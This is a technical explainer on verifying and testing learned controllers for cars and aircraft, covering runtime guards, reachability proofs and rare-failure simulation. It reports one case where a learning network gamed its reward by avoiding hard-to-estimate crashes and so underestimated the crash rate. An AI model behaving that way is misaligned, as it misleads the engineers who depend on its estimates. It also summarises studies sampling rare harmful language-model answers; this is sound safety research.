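For the other four problems, CLIPPER calculated reachable sets even though the specifications were false. It took 15 seconds on one of these, an aeroplane with 12 state variables. Counting these four, it solved ten of the 12 problems, compared with eight for CORA, the next best tool. It was also much faster than the two older tools closest to it in design, one of which took over an hour for the small vehicle.

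These times can't be compared with the ARCH-COMP results, because changing how a model treats time creates a different system. CORA proved the continuous version of the quadrotor benchmark but could not prove the version with separate time steps. For a pendulum, the treatment of time even changes whether the specification holds. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved the specification for a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds while the pendulum moves continuously. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating continuously and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found violations when the pendulum itself moved in steps of 0.05 seconds. A proof about this pendulum is therefore of little use unless the model's timing matches that of the real machine.

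Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on a car that brakes for a stopped obstacle based on images, using a network from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. A second neural network replaces the camera. It generates an image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random numbers, so any proof covers only images it can produce. That earlier paper had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to classify each as safe or unsafe. Its method could analyse at most three control steps at a time, which left 3,868 cells undecided.

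CLIPPER proved another 1,116 of these cells safe. Some required no analysis of the network, because the car would stop in time even if it never braked. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the whole grid, remain unresolved. The experiments as a whole took 120 hours of computing on graphics processors.

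## The case for proving a simple guard instead of the controller

The closed-loop tools in the 2026 competition handled networks of at most 1,000 neurons, far too few for a controller that drives from camera images. Engineers can avoid this limit by placing a guard between the network and the brakes and proving that the guard never lets through a command that makes a crash unavoidable. Because they prove nothing about the network, it can be any size, and its makers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

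### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not change them, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting.

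A braking command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. If a command might put the machine in a state from which the fallback can't recover, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

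Aircraft already use this principle. Sha describes a flight guidance system that meets only level C of the aviation software standard but steers an autopilot that meets level A. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the main one is in use.

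Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the theorem behind such guards. Let x be the machine's state, u a command and F(x, u) the state one step later. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as those in which the car has not hit anything. Engineers have to find a set S inside A and a fallback controller b such that

if x is in S, then F(x, b(x)) is in S.

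At each step, the monitor calculates F(x, u) for the network's command u. If the result is in S, the monitor lets u through, and otherwise it sends the fallback b(x) instead. A machine that starts in S never leaves it, because every command it receives is either one the monitor has checked or the fallback, which always keeps the state in S. The proof doesn't depend on how the network chose u, so it also holds when a faulty program or a human driver chooses u.

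S is usually smaller than A, because it has to exclude the states in which no command can prevent a crash any more.

The theorem needs all of the following:

- The machine starts in S.
- The equations F match the real machine. If they are only approximate, engineers must put limits on the error, and every possible next state must lie in S.
- The monitor knows the true state x.
- The brakes and other actuators do what the fallback commands. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work.
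- The monitor and the fallback are free of relevant faults and finish their calculations in time, and no fault in the network's software can corrupt them.
- A leaves out every outcome that the engineers want to prevent.

The fallback can be much simpler than the network because it only has to keep the machine safe, not do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as fundamental to Simplex. But engineers still have to design a fallback for each machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies Simplex to two systems that use deep learning, and each needed its own switching rule.

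### How early the guard must brake

Consider again the car that approaches a stopped obstacle, now at 20 metres per second. The guard's fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to respond. If the car holds its speed during the delay, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres.

The guard must therefore act before the distance falls below 43 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the guard has to act if the distance would fall below 43 metres before the next check. It needs a larger margin if the network can still accelerate the car during the delay. At 2 metres per second squared, the car would reach 21 metres per second before it began to brake, and the total stopping distance would be 47 metres.

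Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs 10 + 66.7, or about 77 metres, to stop. A guard that acts at 43 metres acts too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a car that can brake twice as hard.

Engineers could assume the lower figure on every road. On a dry road, the guard would then take control 33 metres, or about 1.7 seconds at this speed, earlier than necessary. They could instead have the car estimate the road's grip, but then the guarantee would depend on that estimate.

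### Shields, filters and rules of the road

Simplex switches abruptly, and the machine may swing back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out actuators, and that passengers would dislike a car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. If the network outputs u₀, the filter solves this problem at every step:

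choose u to minimise (u − u₀)², subject to the barrier condition.

The barrier function for the braking car required at least 50% braking at 35 metres and 20 metres per second. If the network commands 30% braking there, the filter raises it to 50%, but it leaves a command of 70% unchanged. For these gentler corrections, engineers need a suitable barrier function and enough computing power to solve the problem in real time.

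A shield suits a learner that chooses between separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a specification and a simplified, finite-state model of the surroundings. Software combines the two into a game in which the surroundings make the worst move the model permits. The shield allows only actions that leave the system able to avoid breaking the specification.

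One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening it above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow from 94 litres could fill the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in the model, that action could lead to a violation. If the real surroundings do something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds.

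The shield also protects the machine during training, when the learner tries out bad actions. But in one version, the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner still gets the reward. The learner then never has to learn to avoid that action, so the shield must stay on after training.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driving among other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

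d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. As in the motorway condition proved with KeYmaera X, b is the rear car's guaranteed braking and B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. RSS also assumes the rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds.

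When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms in KeYmaera X that no such collisions occur.

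A larger B is more cautious but requires a longer gap between the cars. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 6. The safe distance is 22 metres if B is 8, and 27 metres if B is 10. To allow for the front car stopping instantly, the rear car would have to stay 47 metres behind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such a rule would not allow normal traffic. They want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

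### Checking what the controller claims to see

All these guards need the obstacle's position. If the guard gets its distances from the same detector as the network, and the detector misses an overturned lorry, the guard will miss it too. This may be the most serious objection to guards for cars.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a guard should be verifiable, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They doubt that a conventional guard with its own simple detector can do all of this in a car. Suppose the guard uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and it starts to snow. A guard that treats every reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that reliably tells snow from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

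Their alternative, certified control, makes the main controller supply evidence that its command is safe. The controller can use any software it likes to find the evidence, because the guard only has to check it. For a car that wants to keep going, the procedure is:

1. The controller removes the reflections that it believes come from snow.
2. It sends the guard a selection of the remaining lidar points. The scanner has signed each point digitally, so the controller cannot invent any.
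3. The guard checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
4. If any check fails, the guard blocks the command.

A laser pulse that returns from 60 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path up to that point. If enough pulses return from beyond the stopping distance, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within that distance. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and deletes its reflections, it leaves a gap that the guard will detect.

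Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The guard accepted the evidence when the road was clear and rejected it when the controller had deleted a branch. They proved the guard's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The controller had 2,162 lines, but all but 98 belonged to general-purpose libraries, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the libraries are counted. A modern driving network would be much harder to verify than those libraries.

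The evidence depends on a working scanner, and even a working one can fail to distinguish a paper bag from a rock, because both can leave the same gap in its points. It may also miss a thin pole that fits between the points. Certified control also requires a controller that can supply evidence for its commands, which rules out a single network that outputs only steering and braking.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead has a learned perception system and a safety system cooperate. The two use different algorithms or sensors so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

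The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Main assumptions | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified fallback and a known set of states from which it can recover | Abrupt takeovers, and frequent ones if that set is small |
| Shield | A finite model that includes everything the surroundings might do | Blocks actions that are dangerous only in the model |
| Safety filter | Accurate equations and a barrier function | Small corrections, but more computation |
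| RSS | Limits on how others drive, and correct positions and speeds | Longer gaps and slower traffic as the limits become more cautious |
| Certified control | Trustworthy sensors and a controller that can supply evidence | Interventions on a clear road if the controller fails to supply it |

### Trials in the air and on the ground

The best-known success involved a human controller. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guard called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path its recovery manoeuvre would take, and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain, rather than storing a set S in advance.

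*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. A human was again at the controls, and the filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits.

Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft under an older guard. They fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, but The Air Current reports that the core safety system stayed the same. That system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. In another campaign, the aircraft made 27 autonomous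 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

These flights support the claim that developers can keep changing a controller without rebuilding its guard, but there were far too few of them to measure how often the guard would fail.

Ground trials have been more modest. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combined a learned controller with a verified fallback to keep a wheeled robot within 0.9 metres of its path. On one path the fallback never had to act, and the robot was almost as fast as with the learned controller alone. On a square path the fallback took over, and the switching rules kept it in control for an extended period, with a dwell time of 12.45 seconds. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot.

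### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback has to end somewhere the machine can safely remain. For a car, that might mean stopping. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to circle at a safe height. Even for a car, stopping is safe only under a narrow definition of A. A car that stops in a motorway lane has avoided the obstacle in front, but a lorry may hit it from behind.

Engineers can add the traffic behind the car to the specification, but then there may be no fallback that satisfies it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. They conclude that no car can be guaranteed to avoid all accidents, and RSS is meant only to ensure that the car never causes one. This is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but a passenger can still die in a crash the car was not responsible for.

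Another reply is to switch the guard off where its fallback would do harm. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the fallback manoeuvre. This makes the guard less dangerous but leaves those situations to the pilot. A learned controller in the pilot's place would have to handle them without protection.

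Guards can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may cross the boundary to avoid the ground. A single guard that considers both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more work to build.

### Needless interventions

A cautious guard can take away much of the benefit of using a learned controller. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the recovery regions in the original Simplex design as usually very conservative. Other researchers have enlarged them with reachable sets. Zhong and colleagues instead guarantee a probability of staying safe, which lets the guard handle unbounded random disturbances.

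False alarms can also make people less safe. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt uncomfortable. The designers used these flights to derive a rule that the guard should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The braking guard that always assumes a wet road would break that rule, because on a dry road it acts about 1.7 seconds early.

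Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because engineers know the F-16 and the terrain well. Car makers know less about the next stretch of road, so they have to choose between more false alarms and a weaker guarantee.

A guard can still prevent most crashes when its assumptions sometimes fail. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command once every 10,000 miles, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them. If these failures are independent, the car crashes once every ten million miles. But they may well coincide, as the failures of separately built programs did. On an icy road, for example, the network might brake too late while the guard overestimates the grip. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

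## The case for searching and sampling rare failures in simulation

Even with a guard, engineers need some confidence in the controller itself, and they can't yet get it from a proof when the controller is a large network that drives from camera images. Road testing takes hundreds of millions of miles, but almost all of them are uneventful. In a simulator, testers can skip the empty road and make a car cut in at the worst moment as often as they like. Testing may therefore not have to be exhaustive if testers focus on situations likely to cause failures.

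Testers can search for a failure or estimate how often failures occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) adds an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure. The methods for all three tasks work on both kinds of black box because they only require testers to run the system and observe what it does.

### Searching for a crash

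Falsification is the search for any sequence of events that makes a system break its specification. Random search is slow when failures are rare, so the testing software scores each run by how close it came to failing. For the braking car, the score could be the smallest distance to the obstacle. If detecting the obstacle slightly later cuts that distance from 10 metres to 6, the software tries longer delays. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used this kind of search on Baidu's Apollo driving software, with scenarios taken from real crashes in China. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing.

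Falsification may find a crash that would practically never happen, such as one that requires three drivers to swerve at the same instant. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely crashes instead. A reinforcement learner chooses a disturbance at each time step, such as an error in a distance measurement, and receives these rewards:

- log p at each step, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose
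- zero when the run ends in a failure
- a large penalty when the run ends without one.

The logarithm of an unlikely disturbance's probability is very negative, so the learner receives a larger penalty for choosing it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best possible learner would find the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a crash.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a self-driving lorry's commercial planning software. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the lorry, and the disturbances are errors in the lorry's measurement of the car's position. They also tried a diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use. It learns from the most dangerous 30% of error sequences, generates new ones and repeats.

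| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

These percentages don't measure the lorry's crash rate in traffic. If the assumed errors are realistic, the 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that it crashes in fewer than about 0.15% of such manoeuvres.

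Stress testing found collisions efficiently, but they mostly followed one pattern and depended on errors that were much less likely than those behind the diffusion model's collisions. The penalty for ending a run without a crash partly explains this. When Warner and colleagues reduced it, the learner's errors became more likely, but it caused fewer collisions. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. In five of the nine, the lorry could have braked in time.

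Engineers can use either method to find and fix faults. But they learn of only one fault from 284 collisions with the same cause, and a search that finds no failures may have covered the wrong scenarios.

### Counting crashes that testers provoke

To estimate a crash rate from provoked crashes, testers have to correct for having provoked them. Importance sampling does this by giving each run a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. The weight is

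w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

If the altered simulator makes a certain crash 1,000 times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that crashed, divided by the number of runs. Its average value is correct because Q cancels out. With c(x) equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise,

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · c(x) = Σ P(x) · c(x) = p,

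where p is the true crash probability per run.

Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶. The relative standard error of an estimate from N ordinary runs is √((1 − p)/(Np)), so testers need about 100/p runs, or 100 million, to reduce it to 10%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in general form, with 10^(r+2) runs for a probability of 10^(−r).

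Now suppose 10% of runs crash in the altered simulator and all these crashes have the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁵. The relative standard error becomes √(0.9/(0.1N)), so 900 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%. About 90 of them would crash, giving an estimated crash probability of about 90 × 10⁻⁵ / 900 = 10⁻⁶.

Equal weights are hard to achieve. Suppose there are two types of crash, rear-end and side-on, and each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary traffic. The altered simulator produces rear-end crashes in 9.9% of runs but side-on crashes in only 0.1%. Each side-on crash then has 99 times the weight of a rear-end one, and testers need about 25,000 runs for the same precision. If they stop at 900 runs, there is a 41% chance that they will see no side-on crash, in which case their estimate will be about half the true rate.

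### Crashes that the altered simulator never produces

If the altered simulator never produces side-on crashes, more runs will not correct the estimated crash rate. Testers would estimate a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 10% after 900 runs, and the same rate with a standard error of 1% after 90,000 runs. The true rate is twice as high, but testers could not tell that from the data.

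The mathematics rules this out by requiring Q(x) to be above zero for every run that could occur in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. But testers can't check this condition for crashes they don't know about. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), who use importance sampling on language models, warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights cannot show whether the samples cover failures nobody has observed. The weights may look stable because the failures with the largest weights are missing.

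Testers could guarantee the condition by drawing half of their runs from ordinary traffic. But if a crash has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary traffic and the other half of the runs never produces it, it would still appear only once in four million runs on average. Testers would need about 12 million runs to be 95% sure of seeing it. Most of the reduction from 100 million runs to 900 therefore depends on knowing which situations lead to crashes, and the 900 runs can't confirm that knowledge.

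### Speed-ups in simulated traffic

The gains in practice have varied enormously. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested two learned controllers on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of an American motorway. One relied mainly on lidar, while the other also used camera images. Networks trained on videos of real traffic drove the five other cars. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The researchers found their altered distribution with the cross-entropy method:

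1. Run a batch of simulations and select the most dangerous 1%.
2. Shift the distribution towards the positions, speeds and driving styles in those runs, giving more influence to those that are likely in ordinary traffic.
3. Repeat with the new distribution.
4. Stop changing the distribution, draw fresh runs from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

The resulting traffic boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. This traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, far below the 100,000-fold increase in the worked example. The simulation had about 500 variables, and the researchers kept the altered traffic close to ordinary driving so that the weights stayed manageable and the drivers stayed realistic.

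For the camera-based controller, importance sampling gave a lower estimated rate of dangerous events than ordinary simulation at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the rates were 19 and 43 per 100,000 runs respectively, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues consider their own estimates better calibrated. The gap might be due to chance, or to dangerous events that the altered traffic rarely produced.

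Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by altering fewer of the simulated cars' movements. The cars drive like recorded human drivers almost all the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other movements keep their ordinary probabilities and barely affect the weights, so the weights stay stable even over long trips.

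The network that sets these probabilities also has to learn from rare crashes. Feng and colleagues removed every moment at which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, which eliminated more than 99% of the time steps. They call this dense reinforcement learning, because the remaining data is dense with useful information. The table shows how many tests they needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

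| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

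On the test tracks, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual cars. A realistic test would have taken about 10,000 laps even with accelerated testing, so the researchers used simpler models of human drivers. The last two speed-ups therefore cannot be compared with the others.

One failed experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how a network can learn to miss some crashes. In that version, the network learned from runs that it was influencing, and it underestimated the crash rate. Each crash lowered its reward, by more if the weight was large, so it could improve its reward by avoiding the crashes that were hardest to estimate. The successful version learned from runs with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments. Feng and colleagues could recognise the error because they had also run about 234 million ordinary simulations. Testers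 who need acceleration usually can't run enough ordinary simulations to make that check.

Removing moments can also hide crashes if the software wrongly labels a moment harmless. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, write that existing methods of predicting danger tend to be overly cautious or miss dangerous situations. Their own predictor did better, but they tested it only in simulations of a moon lander and a two-legged walker.

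More recent work has applied these methods to complete driving systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a newer version of Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles in simulated city traffic, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 6,000 runs, which took 936 hours. The tests also revealed specific faults. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the problem.

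These tests can reject a bad system, but they are weak evidence of how well the method measures a good one. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes, so testers would hardly need to speed up the testing. Feng and colleagues checked their method at a much lower rate, about 1.6 crashes in ten million runs of 400 metres, but only in simulation, with a model of an autonomous car.

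Subset simulation instead divides a rare event into steps. Testers might first estimate how often the car comes within 5 metres of another, then how often the gap in those runs falls below 2 metres, and so on. If each of six steps has a probability of 10%, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, although no single step is rare. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said scenarios with many variables limit the similar techniques they already use. Subset simulation can also miss types of crash that don't begin with the near misses it tracks.

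### What a statistical certificate guarantees

A regulator may want a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate. Bensalem and colleagues use a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

The simplest certificate of this type comes from n random runs without a failure. The calculation is the same as for a long drive without a death. For a small ε, testers need

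n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, about 690 runs are enough for testers to state with 99.9% confidence that the car is safe in at least 99% of situations, whatever the size of the network. That still allows the car to crash in one in every hundred situations. For a limit of one in a million at the same confidence, they would need 6.9 million runs without a failure.

The certificate also holds only for the distribution from which testers drew the runs. Suppose they choose the sun's angle uniformly from its full range, and the camera network fails whenever the angle falls in a band covering 0.5% of that range. The car meets the 1% limit, so the certificate is correct. But a commuter who drives west every evening may encounter that band on 5% of journeys. Formal verification over every angle would have exposed this fault, because it doesn't depend on how often each angle occurs.

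Testers can combine certificates with importance sampling, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does to certify failure probabilities for sets of starting states. The certificate then needs a limit on the importance weights, because one unseen failure with a very large weight could invalidate it.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Testers can also deal with failures too rare to appear in a test by extrapolating from the cases that came closest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried this on language models, which developers might test on thousands of queries before users send billions. The same query can sometimes produce a harmless answer and sometimes a harmful one, so they measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny.

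They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Only one query in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher. In many cases, −ln Q(n) fell by roughly the same factor each time n grew tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a 0.0045% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.67% chance, −ln Q(n) falls from 10 to 5. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 8%, and the worst in 100,000 about 29%. In practice, the researchers fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test sample.

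The tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the models and sample sizes, it did so 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far worse. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

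Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample, and the sampled and later queries came from the same source. Real attackers can change their queries when the first ones fail. A similar forecast for cars would face a further problem, because some crashes may have no related near misses. A car that handles every traffic queue smoothly might still drive into an overturned lorry, and a curve fitted to its behaviour in queues would not predict that crash.

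Yang and colleagues use importance sampling on language models instead of extrapolation. They alter a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then correct for the change. For outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. They checked the results using outputs whose true probabilities they could establish independently. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates for outputs rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one failure in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that one car is 20% safer than another.

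### How closely simulators match the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from ordinary simulation. But ordinary simulation may not give the same crash rate as a real road. The weights include P(x), the ordinary probability of each run, which has to be modelled. If a crash requires three unusual manoeuvres in a row, and the model gives each one half its true probability, the estimated rate for that crash will converge on an eighth of the true rate as more runs are added.

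The drivers in a standard traffic simulator can be badly unrealistic. Feng and colleagues used SUMO, whose default drivers are designed never to crash, and replaced those drivers with models based on large records of human driving. O'Kelly and colleagues also learned their traffic models from recordings, but they note that these recordings don't show how people behave around autonomous cars. They say their estimate is meaningful only if testers can model ordinary traffic well enough.

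Many of these tests also bypass the cameras. The planner in *TeraSim* received the exact positions of all surrounding objects, and the real car on Feng and colleagues' test tracks received the positions of the virtual cars by radio. These tests therefore could not have revealed a crash caused by a detector that fails to recognise an overturned lorry. Warner and colleagues included measurement errors, but they assumed that the errors follow a bell curve with a spread that grows with distance. They argue that a real sensor that meets this specification should be at least as safe. But the bell curve describes small errors in an object's position and doesn't cover a detector missing the object completely.

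Simulators can also create failures that would not occur on the road. In the motorway study with KeYmaera X, coarse time steps caused crashes that disappeared with finer ones. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on finding dangerous situations and calls a faithful simulator "a challenge on its own".

A learned world model is a network that generates what a machine would sense next, given its previous measurements and its latest command. Developers can train one on driving videos and then let a controller drive in the generated scenes. The network that replaced the camera in the CLIPPER experiments did a small part of this by generating images from the distance to an obstacle. World models could make simulated images more realistic, but events may still occur more or less often in the simulation than on real roads.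 A model trained on recordings without an overturned lorry has little basis for showing how one looks at dusk, or for estimating how often a car will meet one. A search for failures may also find scenes in which the controller reacts to a flaw in the generated video.

These errors matter less when engineers are searching for failures than when they are estimating how often failures happen. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method can still find dangerous situations when its model of traffic is inaccurate. Engineers can recreate a suspicious simulated crash on a test track to see whether the real car fails too. They can't check a simulated crash rate of one in 100 million miles as quickly, because that would require the real-world driving that the simulation was meant to avoid.

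## Whether the assumptions of a proof hold in the world

A simulated crash rate is only as good as the simulator, and a proof depends on its model in the same way. Every proof about a moving car has the form "if these assumptions hold, the car never enters an unsafe state". For the braking car, engineers assume that:

- the specification excludes everything they want to prevent
- the car knows how far away the obstacle is
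- the brakes, the road and other people behave within stated limits
- the car is still in the conditions the proof covers.

Supporters and critics of proof disagree about how often these assumptions fail in an open environment and whether anyone can check them in time.

### Writing down what counts as safe

Nobody can define a pedestrian as a pattern of pixels, so "never hit a pedestrian" doesn't yet specify what a network that takes in images must do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can state safety precisely for a whole vehicle even when they can't do so for its object detector. For example, they could require the car to stay at least a metre from every person. But the car has only images to work from, so the proof needs an assumption about how well the car locates people.

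Another option is to write the specification as a logical formula that uses a neural network to identify people. The proof then covers only what the network classifies as a person. If the network fails to recognise someone lying in the road, the car can run them over without violating the specification.

Some specifications are hard to write even when every word in them is clear. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. This would violate a rule against running red lights, but adding an exception for emergencies would require specifying how much danger to people at the junction is acceptable. They conclude that exceptions define what "correct" means here, and that many of these exceptions depend on personal values.

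Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that ranks rules by priority. If "do not hit anyone" ranks above "stop at red lights", the car may run the light to escape the truck when the junction is clear. The ranking helps less when every option carries some risk. Suppose the truck has a 50% chance of killing the passenger if the car stays put, while crossing has a 2% chance of killing a cyclist. Either choice might break the top rule, so somebody has to decide how to compare the risks.

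O'Kelly and colleagues estimate how often the car comes too close to a collision, instead of using a yes-or-no specification. This avoids the list of exceptions, but it produces a statistic rather than a proof about every case, and engineers still have to decide what "too close" means.

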